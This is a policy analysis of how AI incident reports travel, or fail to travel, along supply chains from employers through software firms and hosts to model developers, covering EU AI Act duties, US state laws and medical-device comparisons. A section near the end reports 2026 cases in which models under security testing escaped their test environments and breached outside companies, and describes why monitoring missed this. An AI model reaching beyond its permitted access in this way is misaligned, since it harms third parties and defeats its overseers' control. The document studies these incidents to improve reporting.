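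Honesty can also spread along a chain. In *Peddling Influence through Intermediaries*, Li (2010) models senders and intermediaries who favour an agenda but also care about their reputations, and finds that the truthfulness of each reinforces that of the other. This is a further reason to doubt the simple formula's assumption that losses are independent. If the software firm expects the host to bury its reports, it has less reason to write careful ones, so one unreliable company may lower the quality of reporting by the companies around it.

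### An experiment with a hiring tool

Hopkins and colleagues offer some direct evidence on how information flows down AI chains, towards the company that has to explain a decision. In their example, the maker of a hiring tool relies on other companies' models to extract text from CVs and predict how good a candidate is. The maker must explain each result, but it can't examine those models as it could its own. Each company therefore passes the next one an explanation along with its output.

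An explanation here is a set of weights that describe how the output would change if the applicant's details changed slightly. Each company estimates the weights for its own model and uses the chain rule from calculus to combine them with the weights it received. Companies estimate the weights by running a model on many slightly altered inputs, so every set contains some error. The last company could in principle run those tests on the whole chain, but Hopkins and colleagues note that this could raise its API costs a hundredfold or more.

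They compared this pieced-together explanation with one made by somebody who could test the whole chain at once. For a chain of d models, they prove that the expected squared error is at most

C₃^(d−1) × (error of the first explanation) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)).

C₃ grows with how strongly each model reacts to its inputs and with the noise in each estimate. C₄ reflects the new error each company adds. For example, if the first error and C₄ are both 0.1 and C₃ is 1.5, the bound rises to 0.81 by the fourth model and keeps growing. If C₃ is 0.5 instead, the bound is only 0.19 at that point and never passes 0.2.

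Hopkins and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which is accurate when C₃ is above 1. When C₃ is below 1, each model reduces the errors it inherits and the total error levels off. They construct a chain in which the error equals the bound, so the bound can't be tightened in general. But they don't measure C₃ in commercial products, so nobody can predict from this result how quickly a real hiring tool's explanations would deteriorate.

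They then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data that described each applicant by 12 numbers. They varied the length of the chain and the number of suppliers at each stage, and ran 50 trials with 100 applicants in each. As the chain got longer or wider, the pieced-together explanations resembled the direct ones less and became less useful to applicants. Applicants who followed the pieced-together advice consistently had to change more about themselves to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The results are plotted as trends, so there is no figure for the loss per link to compare with the 3% or the 20% above.

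Part of this also applies to reports sent up the chain. The software firm that forwards an employer's complaint also relies on an account it can't check, and adds an uncertain account of its own component. If it wrongly says that its settings had no effect, the host will assume that's true, and the developer may look for the fault in the wrong place.

The mathematics applies less well. The proof assumes unbiased random errors, whereas a company reporting on its own product tends to make it look better. In the simulations, every explanation arrives, while a real report may never leave the employer. But a company can attach the original evidence to a report, and a CV copied unchanged through four companies loses no accuracy. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their result has implications for information passing of any kind, which is a sensible warning but goes beyond what they proved.

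### What an intermediary can add

Much of what an intermediary fails to pass on is not worth passing on, although in the models so far it mostly counts as a loss. Employers will complain about the assistant when they have misread a score, written a vague job ad or forgotten a password. A developer that received every complaint would need many people to read them and might miss the serious ones.

Suppose the software firm receives 1,000 complaints, of which 50 concern a real fault in the model. It forwards 80% of those 50 and 4% of the rest, so the developer gets 78 complaints, 40 of them about real faults. The filtering raises the share of complaints worth the developer's time from one in twenty to about half. For a developer with few staff, this could easily be worth losing the ten complaints about real faults that the firm failed to forward.

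A second company that filters in the same way would leave 32 real complaints and one or two false ones. After four such companies, about 20 of the 50 real complaints remain (the 41% from earlier), and the false ones are already gone. The first filter removes most of the false complaints, and the later ones mainly discard real ones. This assumes that each company makes its mistakes independently and brings no new evidence. A later company might improve the selection if it could check something the software firm couldn't, such as the host's own logs.

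*Designing Communication Hierarchies* (Migrow, 2018) reaches a compatible result by studying how a manager should arrange communication among employees who each know something and have their own biases. Under simple conditions, the best network has a single intermediary who speaks directly to the manager. Similarly, reports from many employers might be more useful once the software firm has combined them, because it can see that five of them mention career breaks. The result supports having one intermediary combine reports, but not a series of four.

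Intermediaries may also know things the developer doesn't. The software firm knows what cutoff its code uses to discard applicants and which setting it changed last month. In a model of persuasion, Murra-Anton and Serrano (2023) find that such private knowledge helps the final receiver only if it is accurate enough, by a measure they propose. They also find that an intermediary's presence generally changes how the original sender behaves, since the sender tries to persuade the intermediary first. An employer that wants to keep using the assistant might tell the software firm whatever would convince it that forwarding the complaint is unnecessary.

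Some companies in the chain also have more local knowledge than others. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the intermediaries in AI supply chains as specialised firms that typically have no direct contact with end users. The software firm built the product and talks to the employers, so the argument from local knowledge favours it over the host or the maker of the general assistant. But the software firm also has the most to lose if the fault turns out to be in its own settings.

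## What must deployers report, and to whom?

The software firm might not report a fault voluntarily, because it has so much to lose from admitting one. The EU's AI Act makes some reports compulsory. An employer that finds serious harm must tell the software firm, which must tell a public authority. But neither has to tell the model's developer, unless the developer also made the product. Most of these reporting duties won't apply until December 2027.

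### What the employer has to pass on

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act covers organisations that use high-risk systems, which include most tools for screening job applicants. An employer that uses an AI screening assistant must monitor it in line with the software firm's instructions and, where relevant, send the firm what it learns. If the employer comes to believe that the assistant endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must inform the software firm and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the assistant.

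For a *serious incident*, the employer must inform the software firm immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the firm, it has to take over the firm's own duty to report. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, a Polish newspaper's guide to the rules, lists four results that make an incident serious:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
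- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The system can cause these indirectly, for instance when a person acts on a faulty result. The duty therefore still applies to the employer when a recruiter made the final decision.

One wrongly low score is probably not a serious incident. But if the assistant marks applicants down for career breaks, and most of the applicants who took them are women, the rejections could amount to indirect sex discrimination, which EU law forbids. The employer would have to compare the rejected applicants with each other to recognise this. The duty to inform starts only when the employer has identified an incident, so an employer that never looks has no duty to report. The definition of a serious incident also leaves room for argument. DLA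 Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that industry has criticised many of its terms as vague or undefined.

The Act doesn't define "immediately". The European Commission interpreted it as within 24 hours in draft guidance published on 26 September 2025, about eight weeks after the Act's deadline for that guidance. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. But at the end of May 2026, the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still offered only the draft, so the 24-hour limit is best treated as a proposal.

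### What the software firm has to report

Under Article 72, the software firm must run a post-market monitoring system, collecting and analysing data on how the assistant performs for as long as it is in use, even if the employer never complains. Some of that data has to come from employers. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

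Article 73 then requires the firm to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. The firm must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and in any case within a fixed number of days. The table compares these deadlines with those that some developers accept under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

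| What happened | Software firm, under Article 73 | Developer, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of people's rights | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the law, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the employer discovers the discrimination and takes 12 days to tell the software firm. If the 15 days start when the employer finds out, the firm has three days left to report. But "where applicable" might refer only to cases in which the employer has to report in the firm's place. The firm would then have its full 15 days, and the authority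 might not hear about the incident for 27 days. This narrower reading gives the firm more time, but it removes the pressure on it to make its customers report quickly.

The software firm may also not realise that it faces the two-day limit for a widespread infringement, which is a breach that harms people across several member states. An employer that recruits in one country would see an ordinary incident with a 15-day limit, but the same fault could put a firm with customers in five countries under the two-day limit. The firm would only realise this if it compared its customers' complaints.

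A firm that doesn't yet know the cause may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. That restriction applies to the provider of the system, so a developer or cloud host that hasn't heard of the incident can still replace the model with a new version, and the provider may then be unable to reproduce the fault.

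The authority has seven days after receiving the report to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission immediately, and for breaches of fundamental rights it also informs the national bodies that protect those rights. The authority isn't required to inform the developer either.

The draft guidance may also miss faults that arise when systems interact. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that it assumes one system and one cause. Their example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed up prices without any agreement between the sellers. In the recruitment case, a personnel system might send the assistant badly formatted dates, which the assistant reads as gaps in employment. Each maker could test its own product, find nothing wrong and conclude in good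 faith that there was nothing to report.

### When these duties start to apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have their own safety laws.

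Articles 25 and 26 are in the postponed sections, but Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter and still seem to apply from August 2026. On paper, then, the software firm already has to report serious incidents, but the employer doesn't yet have to tell the firm about them.

The software firm's duty probably has little practical effect yet. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are also in the postponed sections. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover. A regulator might disagree, so a cautious firm would prepare now.

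Schnurr points out that an older EU law, the general regulation on market surveillance, applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. On his reading, the provider of a system must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The regulation doesn't require the provider to monitor for such risks, though, so this duty too depends on the software firm finding out about them.

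### Why the developer may hear nothing

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act has required developers to give companies that build on their models documentation of what the models can and can't do. The Act has no matching rule that requires companies further down the chain to report the results of using a model back to its developer.

Article 25 also mainly helps the companies further down the chain. The Omnibus rewrote parts of it, as the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. When a company turns somebody else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original maker must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. Makers that clearly rule out such a change are still exempt.

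The new Article 25(4) explicitly requires a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with the system's provider. The old wording listed systems, tools, services, components and processes, so lawyers had to argue that a model was one of these. A developer that sells directly to the software firm now clearly needs an agreement with it. When a cloud host sells the model, it is still unclear whether the "third party that supplies" it is the host, the developer or both.

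Schnurr finds a gap in the rules for incidents. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to cooperate with the authorities, but it does not require the companies in the chain to cooperate with each other in the investigation. Suppliers must help only as far as Article 25(4) already requires, and that article exists to help the software firm comply with the law. The firm can therefore ask the developer for help, but the developer has no corresponding right to be told about the incident.

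In practice, the developer might learn of an incident when a software firm asks for help. A firm that suspects the model caused a problem will want to know whether other customers have had it too, and has to describe the problem to ask. But a firm that blames its own settings, or would rather not attract attention, won't ask. In the third and fourth chains, a firm that does ask would go to the host or the maker of the general assistant, either of which may answer without involving the developer.

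The authorities may also fail to link reports about the same fault. According to a recital in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Office, a supervisor within the Commission, generally oversees an AI system when one corporate group makes both the system and the model inside it. Other deployers remain under national authorities. If an independent software firm built the assistant, the firm's report goes to a national authority, while a report from the developer goes to the AI Office. The Commission should hear about both, so its staff could notice that they concern the same fault, but Article 73 doesn't require them to tell the developer.

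### Direct agreements, or one link at a time

The choice between direct and link-by-link agreements affects how much work each company has. Suppose 100 software firms build on the same general assistant, which runs on a model from one cloud host. If every firm signs with the assistant's maker, the cloud host and the model's developer, there are 300 agreements, 100 of them with the developer. If each company signs only with its direct supplier, there are 102 agreements, and the developer signs one.

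Schnurr prefers this second arrangement, partly because it avoids the problem of signing a contract with a company one can't identify. He argues that it uses what each company knows about its direct suppliers and customers, and that it adapts quickly when a company changes supplier. Companies that already do business together also have a reason to keep cooperating. He finds some support in recital 88 of the Act, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". That phrase suggests a supplier the software firm chose itself rather than an unknown one two steps further up.

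Schnurr's case is convincing for routine information, which anyone can check against a published original. He himself recommends publishing whatever isn't sensitive, sharing details that depend on the context under a confidentiality agreement, and giving the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party.

The link-by-link arrangement is much weaker for incident reports, because any company along the chain can fail to forward them. Schnurr distinguishes *pushing* information, where the company that has it sends it unasked, from *pulling*, where the company that needs it asks for it. A developer can't ask about an incident it has never heard of at a company it can't name, so someone further down the chain has to push the report.

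He says that information should also flow upstream, for example to alert a supplier to incidents that its component caused. He concedes that voluntary cooperation may break down when a serious incident makes it most necessary, and suggests supporting it with guidance or other mechanisms, such as a shared incident database like those in aviation and cybersecurity.

The companies could also combine the two arrangements, each signing an agreement with the next company in the chain but reporting serious incidents directly to the developer. This works because the developer can accept reports from companies it has no contract with. The main obstacle is that the software firm may have promised not to share the employer's data. A standard confidentiality exception for incident reports would solve most of this problem.

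### What contracts add

In theory, the developer could create the missing duty by contract, with a flow-down clause that requires every company in the chain to report serious incidents within a day of learning of them.

Developers' published flow-down clauses mostly concern forbidden uses. Google's terms for its early Gemma models, whose weights anyone could download, required anyone who passed a model on to include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable term in the next agreement. OpenAI's rule that zero-retention customers must police their own users has a similar aim. Such clauses restrict what the employer may do, but the developer can't learn from them what the employer did.

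Reporting terms tend to be less demanding. In its acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1, another model with downloadable weights, Meta asked users to report violations and gave them addresses for doing so. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms required customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance. Because Anthropic has to ask first, this requirement helps only once the company suspects something. It also binds only Anthropic's own customers, which in the third chain means the host.

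Even a well-drafted clause is hard to enforce when other companies stand between the developer and the employer. A contract normally binds only its parties, so the developer usually can't sue the employer for failing to report. The developer would have to press the host to press the software firm, which would then have to act against its own customer. And none of these companies can enforce the duty if they don't know there is something to report.

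### The developer's own duty to look

Developers that sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to look for incidents themselves. The Code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires the developers of these models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The chairs who led the drafting said they had assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

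Commitment 9 of the chapter requires signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also make it easier for users, companies that build on or modify the model, and other third parties to report incidents to the developer or the authorities, by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available".

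This comes closest to a direct channel from the employer to the developer, but it is weak. The words "if available" leave it unclear whether a developer without a channel has to create one. A developer also can't write to employers it doesn't know about, so it would have to publish the address and hope that they find it. An employer that bought a recruitment assistant may not know whose model it runs on. The simplest fix would be for the software firm to include the developer's address in its own instructions, but the firm hasn't signed the Code.

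The Code's reporting periods also start later than those in Article 73. The periods of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days run from when the developer becomes aware that its *model* was involved in the incident. If the employer's complaint mentions only the assistant, and nobody tells the developer, the period never starts. A developer can therefore meet every deadline without learning of most of the incidents its model contributed to.

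The initial report covers:

- when the incident happened, what harm resulted and who suffered it
- the events that led to it
- which model was involved, and the evidence of its involvement
- what the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends to the authorities

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. By then it must also have analysed the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that contributed to the incident, and described any related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

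Much of this would be difficult in a long chain, where the developer may never have held the prompts and outputs. One of the Code's recitals says that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of the incident, so developers need to keep track of it beforehand. But the five-year rule covers only what the developer has gathered, so it can't preserve a prompt that the host has already deleted. Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and record what is missing.

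The reporting system has worked at least once. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, and argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. The incident was also easy to detect, because OpenAI was running the models itself and didn't depend on a deployer to report it.

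### Reporting laws in American states

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed laws that require the developer to report incidents.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of the models that took the most computing power to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

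Neither law obliges a deployer to inform the developer. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, so an employer could volunteer one, but it would go to the state rather than the developer. The California law also covers much less than the European rules. It applies to incidents such as catastrophic harm, loss of control over the model, or theft of model weights that leads to injury. It would not cover discriminatory scoring of job applicants, however many people the assistant rejected.

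### Which companies should carry the duties?

These laws differ in whom they regulate. The American laws focus on a few developers, which a small authority can realistically supervise. The AI Act also regulates the companies that build and use products. Those companies are closer to the harm, but there are far more of them.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung discuss this choice in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which covers companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify somebody else's model. These companies can make the model more capable or weaken its safeguards, so rules that bind only the original developer may fail. But downstream developers are numerous, varied and multiplying, so direct regulation could be hard to enforce and could hold back useful products. Williams and colleagues expect governments will need to make the original developers reduce the risks of modification,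 for example by restricting which modifications are possible. They would consider regulating downstream developers too where these can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

That argument is mostly about preventing dangerous modifications, and it applies only partly to reporting. A developer can restrict fine-tuning without knowing who wants to do it, but it can't report a wrongful rejection that only the employer has seen. Reporting also costs less than most safety duties, so requiring it of many small companies is easier to justify.

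Another objection is that duties on one company may lead another to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this. A general-purpose developer first invests in a technology's safety and performance, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use. They share the revenue on terms agreed beforehand. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

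Laufer and colleagues find that a weak minimum safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. Suppose that without any rule, the developer would bring safety to 5 on some scale and the specialist would raise it to 8. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 7, the developer can stop at 3, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference, and the specialist may stop at 7. This can happen only when the minimum is lower than what the companies would have achieved anyway, since the product always has to meet the minimum. Stronger standards for both companies can leave both better off, because each can then rely on the other's effort.

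The model covers investment in safety, not reporting, so its results don't apply directly to reporting rules. But reporting rules could have a similar effect. If the law requires only the software firm to monitor and report, the developer has less reason to pay for its own detection, particularly when what it finds could harm its business. The software firm, in turn, can treat incidents as the developer's responsibility when the law obliges only the developer, as in California.

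The EU has avoided the worst of this by giving duties to both the software firm and the developer. But those duties aren't connected, since the software firm reports to one authority and the developer to another. A fairly small amendment could require the software firm to also inform the developer of a serious incident. In the fourth chain, the software firm might first have to ask the maker of the general assistant which developer's model the assistant uses.

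## How long do reports take, and what do they leave out?

Even if the law required the software firm to inform the developer, the report could arrive too late or contain too little detail to be useful. Legal deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and much of the delay comes before that. Each company in a chain also becomes aware at a different time, so the delays add up.

### Five stages of delay

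In the recruitment case, a report about wrongful rejections has to get through five stages.

1. *Noticing the harm.* Rejected applicants rarely learn why, and recruiters mostly look at the people on the shortlist. Someone has to notice that a good candidate is missing.
2. *Suspecting the AI system.* The employer may first blame a vague job ad, a careless recruiter or a weak set of applicants.
3. *Deciding to report.* Somebody has to judge whether the problem is serious enough, find out where to send the report and perhaps get a lawyer's approval.
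4. *Passing the report on.* The software firm and the cloud host will probably each check their own component before they bother the next company.
5. *Reproducing the fault.* The developer has to get the same wrong result from the model. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change has fixed the problem.

The second and third stages repeat at every company. The software firm has to suspect the model rather than its own settings, and then decide whether to tell the host. The host then faces the same two questions. A company could avoid most of this delay by forwarding the report before investigating, but it would sometimes blame a supplier for its own mistake.

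### An invented timeline

The dates below are invented for the third chain (developer → cloud host → software firm → employer), assuming the EU's reporting duties apply from December 2027 as planned. The host deletes prompts after 30 days.

| Date in 2028 | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 0 | The host switches to a new version of the model, and the assistant starts to mark down applicants with career breaks |
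| 7 February | 28 | A recruiter notices that the assistant rejected someone she knows to be well qualified |
| 21 February | 42 | The employer compares its rejections, finds that most applicants with career breaks failed and that most of them are women, and concludes that this is a serious incident |
| 22 February | 43 | The employer stops using the assistant and informs the software firm and the authority |
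| 7 March | 57 | The software firm reports to the authority and switches the assistant off for its other customers |
| 14 March | 64 | The software firm finds nothing wrong with its own settings and asks the host whether the model has changed |
| 28 March | 78 | The host finds nothing wrong with its settings either and tells the developer |
| 11 April | 92 | The developer reproduces the fault |
| 12 April | 93 | The developer reports to the EU's AI Office |

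Nobody misses a deadline. The employer informs the software firm within 24 hours. The firm reports to the authority 15 days after the employer identified the incident, so it is on time even if the period starts then. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, it has 15 days from 28 March to report, and it does so on the last day.

But the developer first hears of the fault 78 days after it began, and 36 days after the employer recognised it as serious. No deadline covers the first 42 days, when the employer hasn't yet identified an incident, or the three weeks after 7 March, when the software firm and then the host look for the cause.

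The developer also loses evidence because of the delay. The employer's last prompts date from 22 February, so the host deletes them by 23 March, five days before the developer hears about the problem. The developer then has to rely on whatever records the employer and the software firm kept.

This timeline is optimistic in one way, since the software firm and the host both pass the news on although the AI Act doesn't require them to.

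### What each day costs

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the harm done while a report is on its way:

harm during the delay = deployments × harms per deployment per day × days of delay

Suppose 200 other deployments use the new version of the model, and each wrongly rejects one applicant every two days. If nobody intervenes earlier, these deployments will have wrongly rejected 200 × 0.5 × 92 = 9,200 people by the time the developer reproduces the fault on day 92. About 5,000 of these rejections come after the employer has identified the incident.

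The software firm steps in on 7 March, but it can protect only its own customers. If it supplies 20 of the 200 deployments, switching them off saves 20 × 0.5 × 35 = 350 people from wrongful rejection by 11 April. Over the same 35 days, the 180 deployments that other firms supply wrongly reject 3,150 people. Only the host or the developer can prevent those rejections, for instance by going back to the old version, but neither knows that it should.

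If the employer had also sent its report directly to the developer on 22 February, and the developer had again taken two weeks, it would have reproduced the fault on 7 March. That would have spared those 3,150 people, and the host would still have had the employer's prompts from the previous 30 days.

The formula assumes that every deployment has the same fault at the same rate. If the fault appears only with this software firm's settings, the other 180 deployments do no harm, and the developer's late discovery matters little once the firm has acted. At the start, though, nobody knows whether other deployments have the fault, and the developer or the host is better placed than the software firm to find out. The formula also leaves out growth. If the number of deployments doubles while the report is being passed along, the later days cause twice as much harm as the early ones.

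### What the developer needs in order to act

A report can arrive quickly and still be too vague to act on. A developer who is told only "Your model discriminates" learns that somebody is unhappy, but not where to look. To investigate the recruitment fault, the developer would want five things.

| Item | What the developer can do with it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Run the version that produced the score | The employer knows only the product's name, and a summary says "the AI" |
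| Instructions | Check whether a system prompt caused the low scores | The software firm treats its prompt as confidential |
| Inputs | Give the model the same CV and job description again | The host deletes its logs, or the employer may not share applicants' data |
| Tool records | See what the personnel system sent to the assistant | The system's supplier holds the record, and nobody asks for it before it expires |
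| Outcome | Learn who lost out, and why the score was wrong | A lawyer removes the word "discrimination" and the number of people affected |

Companies further up the chain can sometimes recover the first two items. The host should know which version it was running in January, and it may still have the instructions if it kept any of the software firm's traffic. But if a summary leaves out the outcome, neither the host nor the developer can recover it from their logs.

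A precise description of the outcome can also make up for missing inputs. If the report mentions career breaks, the developer can write pairs of artificial CVs that differ only in whether the applicant took two years off, and compare the scores. This test needs no real applicant data, so the developer can run it even if the original CVs are confidential or the log has been deleted. But if the report mentions only "a scoring problem with some CVs", the developer has to guess what to vary.

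Legal caution is harder to overcome, because the people who know most about the outcome may have the most to fear from describing it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, says the European Commission has made clear that a developer doesn't admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident, but that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The assurance also concerns what developers tell the authorities, so it does little to reassure an employer writing to its software supplier, which might later blame the employer in court.

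*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares reporting systems in nine other industries, describes a similar conflict between using reports to learn from incidents and using them to hold companies responsible. Systems that do both are rare, because the prospect of a fine deters people from volunteering what they know. The paper also finds that some model developers offer no channel for reporting harm, and that the existing forms don't always seem to record what harm occurred. An employer that found the developer's form might therefore have nowhere to describe the harm, which is the most useful information in a report.

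### Published dates from 2026

Few real cases have a date for each stage. The best-documented recent ones involve Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for security risks before their release. In 2026, models being tested entered outside companies' systems because Irregular's test environments had unintended internet access. Because these were tests rather than deployments, there were no end users, and each developer dealt directly with Irregular, with no other company in between.

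| Developer | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July, through its own review | 30 July |
| Meta | Probably May | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | Mid-September |

The first row is based on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta gave no date for its incident in the statement reported in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) dates the incidents at all the companies to May, which can't be quite right for Anthropic's.

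Most of the delay was in noticing the incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April it happened. The company started looking on 23 July because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, had identified all three of its incidents by the next day, and published its findings six days after that. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

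Anthropic had the transcripts, and it concedes that both it and the contractor, Irregular, could have checked transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why this is hard. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools also flag most of what models are supposed to do in tests of hacking ability, because it looks suspicious. Wrongful rejections, by contrast, don't stand out because they look like all the other rejections. In both cases, a developer could hold the evidence for months without noticing it.

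Once someone had noticed the problem, companies passed the information on quickly. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told Google by the end of the month, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular. A supplier with several customers can therefore warn the others when one of them discovers a problem. The software firm could likewise warn other employers, and the host could warn other software firms.

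The companies differed more in how long they took to tell the public. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that on 4 August, a day before Meta's disclosure, OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own in Irregular's tests. Google confirmed its three incidents about seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them, according to the Hungarian news report *Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört* (Origo, 2026). Google argued that it didn't need to publish because its Gemini model had stopped by itself and done no harm, but it had informed the three affected companies and the US federal authorities. The last column of the table shows when each company told the public, which may be long after it informed the people who most needed to know.

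The announcements also left out some details a developer would want in a report. Google didn't say which version of Gemini was involved, only that it wasn't the newest. Meta's statement didn't name the model or the service it had entered, though *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. These were public statements rather than incident reports, and the companies may have told each other more in private.

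Irregular held back its account until the relevant customers had commented, out of respect for their processes. A contractor with four customers who each want to speak first may have to wait for the slowest. An outside expert quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, criticised Irregular's account for giving no dates or other details that a reader could check. Irregular suggests that companies agree in advance on how they will share evidence such as transcripts. The companies in the recruitment chain would benefit from doing this, since they may have only 30 days before the host deletes the prompts.

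### Late and missing reports about medical devices

Nobody seems to have published figures on how quickly AI deployers report problems. The closest large body of evidence comes from the medical device industry. Manufacturers in the United States must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

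In a 2025 study in *The BMJ*, Alexander Everhart and his colleagues examined manufacturers' first reports of medical device adverse events from September 2019 to the end of 2022. The sample comprised 13,587 reports of deaths, 1,552,268 of injuries and 2,866,693 of malfunctions, from 3,028 manufacturers, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*.

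| When the manufacturer reported | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 15.5% |

The BMJ Group press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the number of reports that missed the deadline as over 1.2 million. That figure can be reached only by including the reports without a valid date, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, 13.6% of the total, are known to be late, and two-thirds of those took more than six months.

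Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. Everhart and his colleagues suggested that more active enforcement by the FDA could deter late reporting, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. That seems feasible because so many of the late reports came from three companies.

These figures cover only part of the delay, because the 30 days start when the manufacturer hears of the event. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's database come from manufacturers. The database therefore contains little information about what hospitals noticed but never passed on.

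Surveys of health workers, which don't use FDA data, suggest that many events go unreported at that point. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys on harmful events involving medical devices. About 45% of health workers had come across such an event (16 surveys, 4,881 people), but only about 17% had ever reported one (17 surveys, 5,373 people). Results varied widely between surveys, so both averages are rough.

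Some of these people may not know where to send a report. In a survey of intensive-care nurses at a Saudi hospital, *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* found that over 66% had experienced technical errors or errors of use with devices, but only 2% could correctly name the national reporting system. Similarly, a recruiter who has never heard of the model's developer would not know to send it a report.

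*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* also has some evidence on the last stage. It reports that the manufacturer had evaluated the device in 37% of the 5.1 million events that the FDA's database recorded from 2015 to 2019. Manufacturers probably reproduced the fault in fewer cases, because an evaluation doesn't necessarily reproduce it. Only 215 of the reports were about devices with product codes for stand-alone medical software, which is too few to say much about software. That count also misses faults in software inside other devices.

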